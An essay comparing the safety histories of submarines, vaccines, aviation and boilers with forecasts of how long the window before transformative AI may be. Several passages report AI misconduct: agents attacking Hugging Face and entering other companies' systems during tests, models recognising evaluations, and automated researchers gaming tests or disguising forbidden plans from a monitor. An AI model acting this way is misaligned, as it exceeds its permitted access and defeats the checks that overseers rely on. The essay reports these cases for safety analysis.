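The US Navy was less careful with the rest of the submarine. In April 1963 the *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst and flooded the engine room. Within eight months the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE. It requires documents proving that every part that keeps water out or lets the submarine surface has been properly made from the right material and tested. Submarines without a certificate could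 not dive as deep as before.

The Navy lost three submarines outside combat between 1946 and 1963, including the *Thresher*. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now, but it has lost only one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. Luck is very unlikely to explain so large a difference, although submarines also improved in other ways. The Navy could improve quickly after a single accident because it had the power to restrict its own boats until they met the new standard.

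Vaccines against Covid-19 passed through every stage of testing in less than a year. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, Moderna gave the first volunteer its vaccine in March, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December. That vaccine's main trial had about 44,000 participants, many more than most drug trials. In the trial, 162 people who received the placebo caught Covid-19, compared with 8 who received the vaccine.

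The companies saved time by overlapping the stages of testing and by manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments paid for much of this, so the companies did not bear the full cost of a failure. The epidemic also shortened the trial, which could finish when enough participants had caught the disease. Infections were so common that this took less than four months. If the disease had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long.

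Nobody shortened the wait for delayed side effects. The FDA asked for a median of two months of observation after the last dose, on the grounds that most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. The trial was also too small to rule out very rare reactions. By the rule of three, seeing no cases of a reaction among about 22,000 vaccinated people shows only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 7,000.

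Wide use revealed the rarer harms quickly. American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in April 2021, about six weeks after authorising it, because six women among the nearly 7 million people vaccinated had developed an unusual kind of blood clot. Even a much larger trial would probably have missed the clots, and doctors noticed them because they were watching for such reactions.

Private flying shows how little time and accidents can do by themselves to make a technology safer. Private planes and other small aircraft in the United States have about one fatal accident per 100,000 flying hours, roughly 160 times the rate for American airlines in 2001–2017, which was one per 16.3 million hours. The rate for private flying was about two per 100,000 hours in the early 1980s, so it has halved in some forty years, a fall of less than 2% a year. Private pilots have about 200 fatal accidents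 a year to learn from, far more than the airlines have, and they share the airlines' weather forecasts, air traffic controllers and accident investigators.

Part of the difference is a matter of choice. Regulators let private pilots fly alone, with less training and fewer backup systems, because the people at risk have mostly chosen to take it. Private pilots also use small airfields and fly in bad weather that airlines avoid.

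Apart from anything its users learn, heavy use can make a technology safer by spreading the cost of each improvement over more people. Suppose a safety device costs $100,000 for an airliner that makes four flights a day with 100 passengers each. Over twenty years, that is about three cents per passenger. A simpler device that costs $10,000 for a private plane flying 100 hours a year comes to $5 per flight hour over the same period.

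### What the fast cases had ready beforehand

The fast cases look slower if we count from the start of the research they relied on. Researchers injected messenger RNA, the material in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, into mice in 1990. After the SARS outbreak of 2003 they studied coronaviruses related to the one that causes Covid-19, and by 2017 they had worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that produces the best immune response. The Covid-19 vaccines took eleven months to develop once the virus's genetic sequence was known, but they came about thirty years after the mouse experiments.

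Jet safety improved about sevenfold in the first ten years, after people had flown propeller aircraft for half a century. SUBSAFE's engineers already had X-rays and other ways to inspect metal, and had to insist that shipyards use them and keep the records. The first nuclear submarines are the hardest case to explain by earlier experience, since the first reactor had run only in 1942. The Navy still borrowed a lot from ordinary steam engineering, and it partly made up for its lack of reactor experience by building a prototype on land, where a failure would have been easier to handle.

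Borrowed knowledge only covers dangers that the new technology shares with the old one. Jet designers knew about weather, navigation and engine fires, but the Comet flew higher than earlier airliners, so its cabin had to withstand more pressure on every flight. Engineers underestimated the resulting fatigue and learned of their mistake from crashes. The builders of long bridges knew how to carry heavy loads, but the effects of wind surprised them. We should therefore expect the fastest progress on familiar dangers, and a technology that differs greatly from earlier ones will probably have more unfamiliar dangers.

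In each fast case, someone could also stop or restrict use until the evidence was good enough. The Navy kept uncertified submarines out of deep water, and the FDA kept vaccines off the market until trial results were in. Stopping is easier when people have an alternative. Airlines could ground the 737 MAX within days because they had other aircraft to fly, while Japan had to import much more fuel when it shut down its reactors after Fukushima. A steamboat owner in the 1830s who stopped to rebuild a boiler would have lost passengers to competitors on the same river who kept running.

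## How long the window before transformative AI may be

How many fixes AI developers can make before transformative AI arrives depends on how long the preparation window is, how much people use AI during it, and how many failures developers can learn from. Forecasts of the window's length range from a few months to several decades.

### The forecasts in years

The shortest forecasts come from people who study how much AI already speeds up its own development. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It found that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in the past year, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The models' test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI caused most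 of the speed-up, mainly by assisting human researchers.

Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7). They used several methods to predict when a company could replace all its human researchers, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

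Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Three months earlier, the fastest version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Such a surprising result may mean that the estimate is too high, and outsiders can't easily check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the evidence could help other companies go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

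The forecasts also change quickly. Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026 (*a visualization of changing agi timelines*, 2026). In the three months to April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In an August update from the AI Futures Project, another of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, still gave a 20% chance that even this milestone would come after 2034. After METR's report, Lifland shortened his estimate of the window by about three years in a single revision, moving his median for the automated researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

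Other forecasters also think 2027 is possible. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, who used to lead AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. By superintelligence he means AI much better than humans at almost everything. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but a company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast because companies also set targets to motivate staff and attract investors.

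The panel surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects a much longer wait. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the chance by 2050 is about 40%, and the median date would be in the late 2050s.

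The panel also answered a question closer to the definition of transformative AI. On a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, the experts gave AI an average 35% chance of ranking with agriculture or higher by 2040. Their answers on artificial general intelligence imply only about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Many of them may therefore expect AI to transform society before it can do nearly every office job better than a top professional.

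The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and at least one of the panel's short-term predictions was too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. While the Institute's survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

But tests like this may exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam argues that they favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. In real use at OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the fast forecasts imply. Naam relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable data, while METR's findings come from Anthropic alone. The companies may differ, or AI may be speeding up the parts of research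 that benchmarks measure, with little effect on the rest.

| Source | Milestone | Date | Time from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's interview with Christiano | Superintelligence | One in three by November 2027 | 11 months |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | Up to 13 months |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 15 months |
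| Forecasting Research Institute | AI ranks with agriculture or higher | 35% chance by 2040 | 14 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Artificial general intelligence | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 years |

### What a slowdown would add

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment (making AI do what people intend).

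An extra year or two is short compared with the decades that the four industries took to become safe. It would cut the risk by 7–14% at flying's long-run pace of 7% a year, or by 18–33% at the 18% a year of the first decade of jets. Amodei's claim therefore depends on much faster progress than these industries averaged.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme did work that fast, because its inspection methods already existed. Alignment looks more like collision warnings, which engineers had to invent. Christiano told Patel that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves. That might be quick, but it would mean trusting the systems people are trying to make safe.

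The measures companies have proposed would lengthen the window by much less than a year. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a pause and proposes speed limits, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a better model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this waiting period would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment. If it kept this up, Lifland estimates that the same two milestones would come about two and four weeks later. Starting one large training run six weeks late, while other research continues, would add only two or three days.

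Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14-day wait. He supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of ability. Even if each generation's wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days. Lifland's estimates are lower, presumably because researchers would keep working with the previous model while they waited.

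Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an international agreement. Amodei objects to a pause because authoritarian states might build the technology first, and because benefits such as new medicines would come later. Companies also find it hard to slow down alone, because each week a company waits, its rivals can win its customers, investors and researchers (Rodriguez 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). Steamboat owners who stopped to rebuild a boiler could likewise lose business to rivals.

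### Use grows much faster than flying did

Airlines carried about 31 million passengers in 1950 and about 5 billion in 2025, an increase of 7% a year. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, so the number nearly tripled each year. At that pace, the number of ChatGPT users would grow by the same factor in less than five years as the number of airline passengers did in 75.

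Revenue is a rough measure of how much work people give to AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covers. Growth had apparently slowed by November, when Patel asked Christiano why. Since AI keeps getting cheaper, use has probably grown faster than revenue.

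AI can spread this quickly because people use it through phones and computers they already own, and an AI company can run more copies of a model as soon as it has the chips. By contrast, an airline that wants to fly twice as much must buy aircraft, train crews and find space at airports. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, increase use further because one person can run many at once.

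When use grows this fast, most of it is recent. If it grew eightfold every year, the latest year would account for seven-eighths of all use so far. By contrast, jet flights in 2025 made up only 3% of all jet flights since 1959.

But each model builds up only a short record, because companies replace their models within months and the record partly starts over with each new version. OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Sol at the start of October (Mowshowitz, *AI #188*) and had released GPT-6.2 Sol within seven weeks (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

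Suppose a model does 100 million tasks a day for seven weeks, or 4.9 billion tasks. If a certain failure never happens in that time, the rule of three gives a rate below about 1 in 1.6 billion tasks. Wide use can therefore reveal rare failures quickly if they are obvious when they happen. A harm that took 18 months to appear, as rofecoxib's did, would emerge about ten versions later.

This record is also weak evidence about a more capable model, which may be able to do harm that the old one couldn't. Tests before release have a different weakness, because the model may recognise them. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could tell it was in a test about half the time. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even millions of clean test runs are poor evidence of how it will behave in use.

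### Accidents so far

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic's Claude gained access to three companies' systems during a security evaluation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. The UK's AI Security Institute has documented further unauthorised online actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models.

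The first two cases count as two accidents if we count events, or four if we count the organisations affected. The same choice arises with the three reactors at Fukushima. Both counts are minimums, since Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry. We also can't calculate an accident rate, because the agents were in tests and the companies haven't published the number of test runs. The hundreds of millions of people who use their products are not the right measure of exposure.

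Nobody was hurt, so these cases resemble the near misses that came before the large nuclear accidents. Reactor accidents followed their warnings by 2 to 12 years, but Amodei fears that models are improving so quickly that a similar group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.

The companies responded much faster than most of the aviation industry did. In August OpenAI paused training of its latest model for just over two weeks (The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). In September, two months after the attack, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators about the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release because of alignment failures, and the leading companies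 signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

These steps make it easier to notice a problem or to wait, but they don't remove the cause. Developers train models by rewarding high scores. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He doesn't think anyone can rely on any of the available fixes yet. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI released Astra even though its outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. The airline that flew the Comet took a similar risk when it resumed flights before anyone knew why one of the planes had broken up.

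### Fewer years but more experience

A shorter window doesn't always mean less useful experience. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that incredibly powerful AI would probably come after AI that was merely very powerful and had already changed the economy. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. The name is misleading, because AI has large effects sooner in a slow takeoff. People use the weaker systems, earn money from them, and use the money and the systems to build better ones.

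Suppose that AI becomes capable enough to teach us something about dangerous systems at one date, and becomes dangerous at a later one:

| | Gradual path | Sudden path |
|---|---|---|
| Capable enough to learn from | Year 3 | Year 10 |
| Dangerous | Year 7 | Year 11 |
| Years of useful experience | 4 | 1 |

The gradual path is four years shorter but provides four times as much useful experience. It also gives governments and the public time to see what AI can do before it becomes dangerous.

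The example also shows why the timing of a slowdown matters. A two-year slowdown in year 1 of the gradual path would delay both dates and leave the useful experience at four years, while the same slowdown in year 5 would raise it to six. Amodei makes this argument about the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. The models of that time couldn't act as agents or deceive people in any serious way, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models.

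But waiting for the most useful moment is risky. If AI doubled the pace of research from year 5, the last two years of the gradual path would take only one, and useful experience would fall to three years. Christiano also expects slowing down to be risky once progress is very fast, because someone could steal a powerful model while its developer held it back. He therefore wants companies to pause improvements to their methods now, until they can protect their models and research secrets. He does not expect progress to slow by itself, and he sees no evidence that it will in the next four years (BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026)).

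If the shortest forecasts are right, AI may not follow the gradual path that Christiano described in 2018. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon made the economy double within a year, the economy would not have first doubled over four years, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Developers would have had only two or three years of experience with capable agents, which came into wide use around 2025.

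## Does the history show that AI has too little time?

Flying, nuclear power, medicines and boilers took decades to become safer, and some forecasters expect an automated AI researcher in 2027. Together these suggest an argument that AI has too little time:

1. Hazardous technologies reached mature safety only after decades of use and many accidents.
2. They needed that time, and institutions could not have made them safe much sooner.
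3. People cannot learn to make AI safe much faster than they learned to make earlier technologies safe.
4. The preparation window is only a few years long.
5. So transformative AI will arrive before its safety is mature.

On Windows on Theory, Barak makes a short version of this argument by comparing AI with aviation. "We don't have 50 years", he wrote, because AI might go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade. He added that airlines can track a single outcome, whether the plane landed safely, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

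Barak's conclusion was fairly mild. He rejects the idea that safety will take care of itself once customers demand it, but he thinks humanity could survive even a superintelligence that ignored human wishes. In his view, the damage such a system could do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today the country is poor and isolated.

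The lack of a single outcome to measure is a difficulty for AI, but regulators built a mature testing procedure for medicines, which have no single accident rate either. That procedure works partly because each drug treats particular illnesses at a known dose and its chemistry stays the same after approval. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and companies replace it every few months.

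Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion may be less alarming than it sounds. Jets, reactors and high-pressure boilers all entered service long before they were safe, and people put up with the accidents while engineers improved the designs. It would be much worse for AI to enter service this early only if an immature system could do damage that people could not recover from. That claim needs separate evidence, because none of the four industries threatened everyone at once.

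### Did the industries need the decades they took?

Much of the delay was avoidable. American boilers in the 1880s exploded about ten times as often as insured British boilers had two decades earlier, although American engineers could have copied the British inspections. Closing a tenfold gap would take about 26 years at the rate steamboats became safer, though inspection would not have closed all of it. Airlines also took about two decades to make crew training standard, even though it needed no new technology.

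The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain such delays in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Competing companies cut corners on safety when other people bear the cost of accidents and customers can't easily tell which company is safer. Narayanan and Kapoor find this pattern in American steamboats, meatpacking, clothing factories, mines and early aviation, and argue that it ends once regulators make companies pay for poor safety.

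Steamboats fit this account less well than has been suggested, because the 1838 law had no measurable effect and Congress took another 14 years to pass a stricter one. Driverless cars are a better example. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Uber had to sell its driverless unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Regulators helped bring this about within a few years with light rules and the threat of revoking licences.

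Avoidable delays keep happening, however. Congress already had bills for the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 but passed them only after disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators have also been slow to deal with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. Some AI failures will probably also be harder to detect than others. An agent that breaks into a company's computers gets attention quickly, while a chatbot that slightly worsens millions of people's decisions could go unnoticed for years, as the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib did.

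The claim that these industries needed all the decades they took is therefore too strong. Submarines and Covid-19 vaccines show how fast a determined institution can move when it can build on earlier research. But the argument that AI has too little time still works with a weaker premise, that institutions usually wait for accidents before they act. For the argument to fail, governments and AI companies would have to act earlier than most of their predecessors did.

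### How fast safety would have to improve

If an accident rate falls by the same percentage every year, a tenfold fall in n years takes a yearly fall of 1 − 10^(−1/n). The pace that AI needs therefore depends heavily on the window:

| Window | Yearly fall needed for a tenfold improvement | Yearly fall needed for a hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 54% | 78% |
| 10 years | 21% | 37% |
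| 24 years | 9% | 17% |
| 40 years | 6% | 11% |

The risk of flying has fallen by about 7% a year over the long run, and it fell by about 18% a year in the first decade of jets. If artificial general intelligence arrives in 2050, 24 years from now, improving at the early jets' pace would be enough to make it a hundred times safer by then. If it arrives in three years, the same improvement would require safety to increase several times faster than it did in any of the four industries over a similar period.

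The main reason to think this possible is that AI systems can do some of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this on ten known failures of small AI models. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy) and obeying a harmful request disguised by a trick (a jailbreak).

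Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each copy read earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After another copy checked the code, the first trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five public tests. The copies shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade them to use the test questions, copy the behaviour of a stronger model, or submit a method that significantly weakened the small model's general abilities.

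The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% after, the method has closed half the gap (0.3 ÷ 0.6). Chen and colleagues combined the test scores using a geometric mean, which favors methods that work on all the tests. A method that closes 80% of the gap on three tests and none on a fourth scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

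The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model pursues a proxy for its goal and ignores what the user wants. For all ten failures, the methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and they kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so varied tests mattered, as varied accidents did for airlines.

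Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven failures that the humans worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and on three of the seven failures, none of their methods both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, so they were easy to beat. The AI result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The size of the AI's lead also depends on whether average or best methods are compared. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the AI closed 85% of the gap on average while the human methods averaged 20%, but the best AI method was only about 20% better than the best human one.

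The agents are cheap, though. Each costs about $4 an hour, so five of them working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips that train the models. A human researcher cost $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours.

Chen and colleagues also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is their most encouraging result, because people will eventually need weaker AI to help make stronger AI safe. But it is easy to overrate, because Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the same audit used for the comparison, and it was almost as capable as the model it was fixing.

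### What automated research leaves undone

The agents sped up only one of the steps between an accident and a safer fleet, devising a fix. Replacing old models is also quick. But someone still has to discover the danger, and the agents had nothing to work towards until people had built a test for it. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures often have no test. Their study's title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covers only failures that are already well understood.

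More serious failures may take much longer to study. In 48 hours, five agents tried about 150 methods, or about 30 each. If a failure appeared only after a model had spent three days on a task, the same search would take at least 90 days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in some they imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. A monitor caught them largely because their written reasoning revealed the cheating, and future models may learn not to reveal it there.

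Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the most important part of alignment work can't be reliably scored. Before a company releases a more capable model, someone must judge how likely it is to be secretly pursuing goals of its own. Nobody can safely find out by putting the model where it could do serious harm, so researchers have to use indirect tests and decide how much each one proves. If people train AIs to do this research by rewarding work that looks right, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

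Different pieces of evidence may also share hidden flaws. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it 1 time in 100,000. But suppose AI systems designed the tests, and there is a 5% chance that those systems share a blind spot that defeats all five. Then the chance of missing the model is at least 1 in 20. Nuclear engineers wrongly assumed independence when they multiplied the failure rates of subsystems that one event could disable together.

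Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects its errors, because later experiments or practical use expose them. They worry that an error about a dangerous AI might come to light only after its release. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems where a test can settle whether a fix works, so this concern limits how far their results extend without refuting them.

Barak doubted that an "AI scientist" would solve the problem for a different reason. He expects no gap between AI becoming able to do expert research by itself and companies deploying powerful agents widely, so there would be no quiet period for solving safety first. Events so far fit this. Companies already sell agents widely, but Anthropic's chart of its own research still shows 0% at the highest level of automation, according to a note by Narayanan.

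Without a gap, faster research may not help much. If AI triples the speed of both safety and capability research, a six-year window shrinks to two years, and researchers do the same six years' worth of safety work they would have done without AI. Automation increases the safety work done before dangerous AI arrives only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research, or if companies shift resources towards safety. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety at all times.

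He also thinks no single discovery will make AI safe. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method for checking whether someone has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used it in 2020. AI might have found the weaknesses sooner, but people would still have had to replace MD5 everywhere.

### How long adoption takes

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that there is little time to make AI safe. They distinguish progress in AI methods, which may be fast, from the time it takes people to build useful products and reorganise their work around them. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

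Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Driverless cars took more than two decades, because companies could expand their testing only as fast as safety allowed. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

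*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so how fast companies develop it matters much less. If this is right, society may have decades to make AI safe. If AI's risk fell by 7% a year, as flying's did, it would fall 18-fold in 40 years.

There is some evidence that adoption is slow. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried them on a given day. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) reports that mainstream businesses are still adopting AI slowly, and its columnist's bank has no chatbot that can sort out a failed transfer. But the use of reasoning models rose sharply once ChatGPT began choosing the model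 automatically, so developers can remove some barriers quickly.

A bigger weakness is that AI can be dangerous without spreading through the economy. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The shortest forecasts also depend mostly on adoption by a few AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they finish training it. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market in 2035, but that this is the wrong question. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the opposing view, that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after arriving, even though electricity and the internet took decades.

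AI companies are the best place to look for evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Narayanan replies that software companies now write much more code with AI, but it is unclear how much better their products have become for users. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will do the work that is hard to specify. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have also concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

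Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) again defends their view "unless and until" such a break occurs. People with the shortest forecasts expect that break soon. The dispute about how much time we have is therefore mostly about whether AI research will keep needing people, and we can learn little about that from electricity's slow spread through factories.

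### If nobody is left to learn from a failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim than the argument from history. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that people elsewhere can learn from an exploded nuclear power plant and do better next time, but that humanity gets only one chance with superintelligence. If they are right, a longer window would not let people learn the way the airlines did. Jets had 645 fatal accidents on the way to their present safety, and after each one there were still investigators to study it.

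They don't expect AI to help much with alignment either, because people have no good way to tell whether a proposed solution works. An AI would already have to be very capable and well aligned before anyone could rely on its help. Bowkis and colleagues have a similar worry about work that people cannot check.

In *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies with the people responsible for air safety. After one engine failure, investigators traced the cause to a crack in a fan blade that had been through 32,636 cycles of use, and inspectors found 15 other cracked blades in engines of that type. NASA accepts at most a 1 in 270 chance that a launch will kill its crew. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, and even 10% is 27 times NASA's limit. The comparison seems a fair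 criticism of the companies, but aviation reached its present standards only after decades of accidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that weaker systems will fail first, in situations people can survive. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would switch it off long before putting it in charge of anything important.

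This reply is weakest if a system behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can detect it by looking inside a model and by using other AI systems. However, some models can recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in early tests is less reassuring than it would be for the paperclip robot.

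The incidents of July 2026 support both sides. Agents failed in ways that people survived, and the companies changed their practices afterwards. But the agents also got into other companies' systems from inside tests, so developers did not fully control where the early failures happened. Even good lessons from weaker systems may not be enough, just as experience with shorter bridges did not prepare engineers for the Tacoma Narrows collapse. Those engineers could build a stiffer replacement, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would get that opportunity with superintelligence. Smaller steps between generations of models would make such surprises less likely, but could not rule them out.

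Jason Crawford's *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, published by The Roots of Progress, describes how the Wright brothers reduced their risk of dying in a crash. Otto Lilienthal had made many successful glider flights before he lost control of one and died. No theory could tell the Wrights how to control an aeroplane, and some of the published data were wrong, so they had to build one and fly it. At first they often flew their gliders from the ground like kites, and when they went up themselves they stayed low, over soft sand. They added a motor only after years of work on control. Samuel Langley had more money and a head start but put power first, and his machine crashed into the Potomac.

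Crawford does not claim that the same pattern applies to AI. If it does, it counts against hoping to make AI safe entirely in advance, since the Wrights could not have made flying safe before flying. It also counts against making AI more powerful before learning to control it. Today's models would correspond to the gliders. But what the Wrights learned from gliding still applied once they added a motor, whereas a more capable AI may behave differently in tests than in use.

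### Delay, staged release, early work or waiting

| Response | Makes most sense if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The first serious failure could be impossible to recover from | Rivals keep going, or nobody uses the extra time well |
| Staged release | Weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones | Systems behave well until they are powerful |
| Safety work now | Defences take years to build and install | Later systems differ too much from today's |
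| Waiting | Dangers appear early and fixes come quickly | The first clear warning comes too late |

Delay follows most directly from Yudkowsky and Soares's view that no one can build superintelligence safely in anything like present conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose enforcing a delay by limiting who may build powerful AI, because people would then depend on a few companies, and a single flaw or theft could affect everyone. They worry more about people using AI to gain power or harm others than about AI escaping control, and would make powerful AI widely available for defence.

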